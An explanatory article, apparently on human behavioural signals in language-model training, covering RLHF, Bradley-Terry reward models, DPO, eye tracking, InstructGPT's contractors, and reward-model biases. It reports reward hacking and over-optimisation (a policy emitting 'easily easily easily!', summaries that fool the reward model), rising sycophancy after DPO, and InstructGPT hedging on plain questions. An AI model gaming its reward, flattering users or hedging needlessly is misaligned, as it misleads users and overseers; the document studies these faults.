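# Using human behavioural signals to improve and align language models

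## Behavioural signals and how a language model learns from them

A behavioural signal is a record of something a person does, such as which of two answers they choose, which words they look at, where they click, or how long they hesitate before typing. Developers train language models on these records as well as on written text, which makes up most of the training data. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Careful comparisons are expensive to collect, which is one reason researchers have also tried signals that people produce without being asked, such as eye and mouse movements.

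### Language models, fine-tuning and reward

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. After training on a very large amount of text, it can continue almost any text, but this is a different skill from answering a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had been through only the first stage of training, continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through RLHF and related training stages, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

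Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective set of data. In the simplest form, the data are examples of good answers, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. RLHF works on whole answers and needs a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into the score. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, and the developer adjusts it so that its answers score higher. The reward model stands in for human raters, who could not read every answer the policy writes during training. Lambert stresses that it is only a proxy for them, and a policy trained too hard against it can score higher without giving better answers.

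### What the signals are evidence of

Some signals record a judgement, such as when a rater ranks two answers or a user presses a thumbs-up button under one. Rankings are commonly used in training, and they are often collected on a finer scale than the training uses. Some early projects asked raters to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, and then kept only which answer they preferred. A thumbs-up doesn't compare the answer with another, and users can choose whether to give one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such optional ratings tend to mark very good or very bad answers, so a developer should not read them like replies to a direct question.

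Gaze and pauses are evidence of where a person directed attention or mental effort, but not of what they concluded. Metz and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of feedback from 141 papers, in which gaze, like facial expressions, is feedback given unintentionally. They class thinking time as "meta-feedback", which is information about the state of the person judging, such as how much they know, that helps to interpret the judgement.

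Recorded computer work is evidence of skill. If software logs each click and keystroke while an employee reconciles two spreadsheets, the log demonstrates how to do the task, and a model can learn to imitate it. The taxonomy classifies demonstrations as instruction. Learning from them assumes that the person did the job well, or at least that the developer knows how far to trust that person's work.

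The same kind of recording can belong to different categories depending on how it is used. For example, mouse movements may show what a reader attended to in a chatbot's answer, or how to file an invoice in an accounting program.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a ranking or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement, though the person did not mean it as one. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) explains that the distinction comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines, and that people who give implicit feedback are pursuing a task of their own and may not know that anyone is using their behaviour to assess relevance. For example, someone who clicks on the third search result wants to see the page, but the click also gives the search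 engine a hint about how good its ranking is.

Explicit and implicit feedback differ in how hard they are to turn into a training value. Metz and colleagues describe all feedback as a raw measurement that some procedure has to translate into a value for training. For a button or a slider, the translation is trivial because the measurement already is the value. Interpreting a frown or a long look requires a statistical model, which introduces its own errors. So although implicit feedback is plentiful and cheap per item, someone has to justify the extra inference needed before the reward model can use it.

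The line between implicit and explicit feedback is not sharp. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats follow-up messages in a chat as implicit feedback, including plain praise, although a person who types "Great job!" surely means it as a compliment. Corrections fit the label better, because a user who writes one mostly wants the mistake fixed. Some researchers collect both kinds of feedback from the same people to compare them. For example, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) records mouse and gaze data from people who also stated which chatbot answers they preferred.

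### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Raters supply choices, while a reward model has to supply numbers. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. With *r* for the score, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

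$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e to the power of −0.8 is about 0.45, and 1 divided by 1.45 is 0.69. The model's prediction is thus a 69% chance that a rater picks A. Training compares this prediction with what the rater did, using a measure of error called the loss:

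$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the rater picked A, the loss is −log 0.69 (a natural logarithm), which is 0.37. If the rater picked B, to which the model gave only a 31% chance, the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters step by step to lower the average loss over all the pairs, which widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong change the parameters most, and pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change them.

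The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons between answers to one prompt cannot establish how those answers rate against answers to another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that the model has well-documented problems as an account of preferences. One of them comes from giving each answer a single score. A group may prefer, by majority, A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that cycle. The pair also doesn't record how the choice was made, so a rater who decided at once and one who agonised for a minute produce the same training example.

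### Training the policy, with and without a reward model

Once the reward model is fitted, standard RLHF trains the policy to maximise the average reward-model score minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards kinds of answer on which the reward model is unreliable, or keep repeating a few high-scoring answers.

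Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer its reference probability, multiplied by e to the power of the reward over β, and then divided by a constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is a sum over every possible answer and very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and what remains for each preference pair is

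$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad s = \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

Here π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and *s* is the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected answer. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer about 20 times more likely (a log-ratio of 3) and the rejected one about 150 times less likely (a log-ratio of −5), the difference between the log-ratios is 8. Multiplying by β gives 0.8, so the loss is again 0.37.

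The DPO loss depends only on the gap, so both answers can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert calls this preference displacement and adds that its practical impact is not well known. More important for behavioural signals, DPO needs ordered pairs, so anyone who wants to use gaze or clicks must first decide which of two answers the behaviour supports.

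### Measuring how people read

The eye sees sharply only in a small central area, the fovea, so readers move their eyes several times a second. An eye tracker estimates where they are looking. A fixation is a pause on one spot, during which the reader takes in text. Fixations in reading typically last 225 to 250 milliseconds, according to the review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. A saccade is the fast jump from one fixation to the next. In alphabetic scripts, saccades are seven to nine letters long on average, and the eye takes in no new visual information during a saccade. A regression is a saccade back to earlier text. Regressions make up 10 to 15% of readers' eye movements.

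Researchers add up the fixations into measures for each word. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) lists such measures for use with language models. For example, a reader might look at the word "lien" for 220 milliseconds, jump back to an earlier word for 180, return to "lien" for 150 and then read on. At the end of the sentence, the reader goes back to "lien" for another 200 milliseconds.

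| Measure | Definition | Value for "lien" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on the word | 220 ms |
| Go-past time | All fixation time from first landing on the word until the eyes move past it to the right, including time on earlier words | 550 ms |
| Total reading time | Summed length of all fixations on the word | 570 ms |

The case for using these numbers goes back to 1980, when the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed the eye-mind assumption, that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) quotes it together with the immediacy assumption, that there is "no appreciable lag" between what a person looks at and what they process.

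*Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, describes a computer model of reading that fetched the next word only after it had finished with the present one. The data came from 14 students who read 15 short passages from the science pages of *Newsweek* and *Time*. The students barely glanced at some words and spent one or two seconds on others, with more time on long or rare words and on passages that introduced a topic or a definition. Later research also found that a word's length, frequency and predictability reliably affect how long readers spend on it.

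The assumption does not hold strictly, though. Processing one word can lengthen the time spent looking at the next, and Carpenter and Just soon relaxed their claim to allow for this spillover. Findelsberger, Hutzler and Hawelka (2019) found it in both experiments of *Spill the load*. Researchers fiercely dispute whether upcoming words also affect the current fixation, which is tied to whether readers process words one at a time or several at once. Readers also skip about 30% of words, and a skipped "the" has a reading time of zero even though the reader knows it is there. Finally, a reader's eyes can keep moving along the lines while their thoughts are elsewhere, as most people have experienced.

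A further problem for training chatbots is that the eye-mind assumption, even where it holds, links looking to processing rather than to approval. A hard-to-read font lengthens fixations, and a sentence that the reader finds brilliant or suspects is false may do the same.

### Where a signal can enter training

*Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) reviews how researchers have connected eye movements to language models. Most of these methods can also use other behavioural signals.

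- As a label, the signal settles what the right output is: gaze may decide which answer in a pair counts as chosen, and a logged click may be the very action that the model has to reproduce.
- As an extra input, the signal goes into the model beside the text, which is how the GazeReward system gives eye-movement features to a reward model.
- As an extra prediction target, the signal is something that the model must predict alongside its main task, for instance how long people spent on each word of a passage while it answers questions about that passage.
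- As a weight on tokens, the signal makes some words count for more, as when a developer multiplies the model's internal representation of each word by its reading time.
- As a term in the loss, the signal changes what counts as an error, either through an added penalty or by setting how wide a gap between two answers the training demands.

How a signal is used determines when it must be available. Labels, prediction targets and loss terms require it only during training. A model that takes gaze as an input, or uses reading times as weights in its computation, needs these data every time it runs, but very few people read with an eye tracker on. Researchers often use predicted gaze instead, which consists of eye-movement measures that a separate model computes from the text alone.

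## Preference rankings: how InstructGPT was trained

OpenAI used people's rankings of answers to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the process in unusual detail, including how OpenAI chose the people who ranked the answers.

### From video clips to written answers

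The method began with simulated robots and computer games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program attempting a task, and asked which clip was better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, while the program trained to get a higher score from the reward model. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. The method also worked where nobody had a formula for the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. But the comparisons had to continue throughout training. In a test with simulated judgements gathered only at the start, the program sometimes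 learned to avoid losing points at Pong without scoring any, so the rallies went on endlessly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Raters saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to make the model's prose more vivid, and raters preferred it to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some raters had judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied the source.

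Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working more closely with their raters. They gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check. They used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Raters preferred this model's summaries 61% of the time over those written by the people who posted. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but correcting for length reduced the preference for the models trained on feedback by only about five percentage points.

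### The contractors and their instructions

For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed people who could judge almost any request. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to choose a team that covered a broad range of them.

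Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly all had a university degree.

The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer, for instance, addresses what the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. Because these aims can conflict, OpenAI had the contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers describe the latter two as what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that favoured compliance. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation is that it usually follows an instruction even when doing so could cause harm.

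### Demonstrations

Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out early InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The contractors had to write the first prompts, because few users of the original GPT-3 phrased their requests as instructions. Over 96% of the data were in English. In nearly half of their prompts, customers asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement. Only about 18% were for question answering or classification, the tasks that dominated academic test sets.

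Training then went through three stages, each with its own set of prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt |
| Policy training | 31,144 | Nothing, since the reward model scored the answers |

In the first stage, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written. The resulting model already followed instructions reasonably well, and models like it produced most of the answers that contractors ranked in the next stage.

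### From one ranking to many pairs

A contractor first graded each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then the contractor ranked all the answers to that prompt, with ties allowed. Every ranking contains a preference for each pair of answers in it. If the order is A, B, C, D, the contractor has preferred A to B, A to C, A to D, B to C, B to D and C to D. A ranking of *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, and the contractor has to read the prompt only once for all of them. OpenAI obtained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs from 33,207 prompts, before discarding ties.

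Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, and at first this led the reward model to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, as one training example, and averaging the Bradley-Terry loss over them. This also took much less computation, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

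OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. A larger reward model could predict the rankings somewhat better, but its training was less stable. Before the last stage, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the contractors' own written answers scored zero on average, which left its predicted rankings unchanged.

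### How far the contractors agreed

Contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same companies without a screening test, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. These figures are similar to the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues measured among researchers judging summaries, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the task. But most comparisons had only one judge because of cost. For those comparisons, we can't tell from the data whether nearly everyone would have made the same choice or half the team would have reversed it.

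To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, against 72.4% for contractors whose judgements they had trained on. The small drop suggests that the reward models generalise well within this team, but it is little evidence about people whom the two companies would never have recruited. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors, who worked under instructions that the researchers wrote, on prompts from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

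### Training the policy without letting it drift

In the last stage, the policy wrote answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy. PPO makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, and it limits how much the policy can change in one step. The quantity that OpenAI maximised was

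$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \log \pi(z) \right]$$

Here 𝔼 is an average, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the policy's answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The policy is π, and π<sub>SFT</sub> is the supervised model it started from. The second part, with the passage *z*, is explained later in this section. The term with β is the penalty for drifting from π<sub>SFT</sub>, called the KL penalty after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is the average of the logarithm in the formula over the policy's answers.

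The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, each about 1.22 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2, so the answer's log-ratio is 50 × 0.2 = 10. If each token is instead 7.4 times as likely, the logarithm is about 2 and the answer's log-ratio is 100. The table compares three invented answers at three values of β. Each entry in the last three columns is the score minus β times the log-ratio.

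| Answer | Score | Log-ratio | β = 0 | β = 0.02 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As likely as before training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Somewhat more likely | 1.5 | 10 | 1.5 | **1.3** | −18.5 |
| Far more likely | 2.0 | 100 | **2.0** | 0.0 | −198 |

With no penalty (β = 0), training favours the answer with the highest score, however unlikely the starting model was to produce it. With β at 2, the penalty for any departure from the starting model exceeds the gain in score, so the policy stays where it is. A value in between lets the policy improve when the gain outweighs the penalty. In OpenAI's tests, contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02. The final models used 0.02.

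Earlier experiments had shown that without a strong enough penalty, a model can earn high scores with poor text. Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out while training a model to write text that a classifier of product reviews would call positive. The model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which scored well but were meaningless. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with weaker and weaker penalties. As the summarisers moved further from the starting model, raters at first liked the summaries better. Then the raters' preference fell while the reward model's prediction of it kept rising, and eventually the summaries that the reward model scored highest were ones that people tended to like less.

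The penalty cannot correct a bad reward, though. Because of a programming error, Ziegler and colleagues once trained a model to get the lowest score instead of the highest, while the penalty still pulled it towards natural language. They had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote only that, in fluent English, whatever the opening passage was about. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished.

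The γ term in the formula addresses a different side effect. After training on rankings, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". A stronger drift penalty didn't repair it, even at 100 times the usual strength. They instead mixed in passages from GPT-3's original training data, the *z* in the formula, and rewarded the policy for still predicting them well. With γ at 27.8, this recovered most of the loss, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

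### What the rankings achieved

The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons. The figure was still 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions.

These comparisons measure how well a model does what customers ask, which GPT-3 was never trained to do, so they don't show that the small model matched the large one in knowledge. They also don't separate the effect of the rankings from that of the demonstrations. A fairer test of the rankings compares the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. Contractors who had not helped produce the training data preferred InstructGPT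 to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

InstructGPT was also generally more accurate than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT generally gave more truthful and informative answers, but the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

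Supervised fine-tuning and policy training of the largest model together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment at that point than training a larger model.

### What did not improve

InstructGPT showed no less social bias than GPT-3 on two tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but without that instruction it had no advantage. When instructed to write offensive text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, as one would expect of a model that follows instructions better.

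The model also went along with false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and listed some. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few such questions. In other cases the model hedged when the answer was plain. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved. The researchers suspected that this hedging came from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. The contractors may have favoured cautious answers in general, and the reward model would then have learned this preference from them.

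### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since changed each part of this procedure. Many have replaced PPO with DPO, which trains on preference pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as PPO-based methods or better, with hardly any tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO still penalises drift implicitly, through the reference model in its loss. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage in which a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing its solution to a mathematics problem with the known result. This stage needs no human opinion, but it works only where answers can be checked.

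The preferences now often come from language models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented language model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the 260,000 pairs used in the DPO stage. For 125,000 of them, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. Nobody compared the two answers; the developers assumed that the larger model's was better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 were longer conversations, also synthetic. The developers chose models with a wide gap in ability because they had found that DPO needed a strong contrast between the two answers in a pair. Their earlier attempt, simply using better models to generate the answers, had brought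 no improvement.

Faults associated with human judgement persisted when people no longer made the comparisons. Before filtering, the *Olmo 3* pairs had a bias related to length, much as human judgements of summaries had. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the pairs that relied on model size.

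Other recent training recipes still use human comparisons, mostly from a few public collections. These include Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and Nvidia's HelpSteer series, for which paid annotators compare or grade answers. Nvidia trained the reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 preference pairs, fewer than OpenAI drew from its rankings in 2022. About 10,000 of Nvidia's pairs came from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, where annotators mark how much better one answer is on a scale from −3 to 3. To make further pairs, the team had a strong model write deliberately bad answers, for instance by giving it a slightly different question, and paired them with good answers from a weaker model.

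*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses human data to train a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them and judging which is better. The paper cites evidence that such models cope better with unfamiliar answers than Bradley-Terry reward models do, which makes them harder for a policy to exploit. The training data combined HelpSteer3, part of a set of 140,000 Arena votes, and synthetic examples about safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this mixture, and its reward model compares every pair of answers that the policy writes to a prompt, work that OpenAI's contractors once did by ranking answers.

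Researchers are also testing how far human and machine judgements can be combined. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses 155,577 preferences from Arena users and labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the same pairs of answers. Some of its reward models are trained on a mix of 45,000 human and 110,000 machine judgements.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) goes furthest in avoiding new human judgements. It calls one stage RLHF, but that stage trains the policy against an existing reward model that anyone can download. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, but the policy's training doesn't use the preferences. Developers who reuse data and reward models this way save the cost of hiring raters, but they inherit the original raters' mistakes and have no contractors of their own to ask about them.

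## Where raters' judgements mislead a reward model

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict which answers raters choose. If raters choose the longer answer slightly more often, length helps the prediction, whether they liked the length itself or the extra information that came with it. Training a policy on this reward can then exaggerate a weak tendency in the raters' choices far beyond what any rater would want.

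The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates problems with the human feedback from problems with the reward model and the policy. Better raters can fix only the first kind, and most of the biases described below involve more than one kind.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward comes from length alone. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions, the Stack Exchange preferences came from upvotes on that group of question-and-answer websites, and the RLCD preferences were generated by a language model. They grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared average reward before and after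 training within each group, where length could hardly affect the result.

| Preference data | Average length before and after training | Share of the reward gain not due to length | Pairs in which the longer answer was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% | 63.1% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on few comparisons, because answers from before and after training were rarely of similar length. The share was 15% with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the answers shorter.

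In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers that won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

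The WebGPT figures also show how much a reward model can amplify raters' bias. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. The reward model was unsure about most pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed the rule that longer is better, which is easier to learn than the raters' other reasons.

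One remedy is to balance the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. This worked well on one of the three datasets, Stack Exchange, where the policy's answers became shorter than before training and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. For RLCD, the scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. For WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the reward model then predicted only 52.6% of people's choices, barely better than chance. Another remedy, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, often stopped the policy from improving at all.

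Newer corrections have had similar trouble. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in reward models that developers had trained to ignore length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who tried balanced data and a reward model with a separate output for length. Both methods weakened the correlation but made the reward model less accurate overall. Because longer answers are sometimes better, the methods also more than doubled the model's failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

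Reward models also respond to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists multiple paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type among the features that can raise a score regardless of content. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one such bias shifts the policy towards exploiting the others.

### How a small error grows

Length bias can lead to over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stretch of training in which measured reward rises while true reward falls. OpenAI researchers had seen this with human raters in their work on summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced the full curve of both rewards as optimisation increased. Doing this with human raters would have taken too many comparisons, so they used the 6-billion-parameter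 reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and checked how those answers scored on the gold model.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score of the picked answers followed the formula

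$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how soon the reward model's errors overtake the gains. The divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly with the number of answers.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gives *d* ≈ 1 and a gold score of about 0.75. The best of 150 gives *d* ≈ 2 and a gold score of 1, which is the peak. The best of 22,000 gives *d* ≈ 3, and the gold score falls back to about 0.75, although the smaller reward model rates these answers higher than the earlier picks. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For PPO, log *d* replaces the second *d* in the formula, and the gold score also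 rises and then falls.

An answer can get the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and stricter selection favours both kinds of answer more strongly. If the overrating were random noise, true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps.

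Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula also implies that it helps to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

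The gold judge is right by definition, so these curves measure only how far a reward model departs from its raters. They leave out the raters' own mistakes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If raters share a bias, more comparisons from them would teach the reward model that bias more accurately.

### Confident wording

Tone can mislead raters who are looking for errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who earned £0.60 per pair of answers, then marked the errors in each answer. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error,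 excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers put the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were generally shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers designed the experiment and do not claim that their own labels are strictly unbiased, but the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' is very large.

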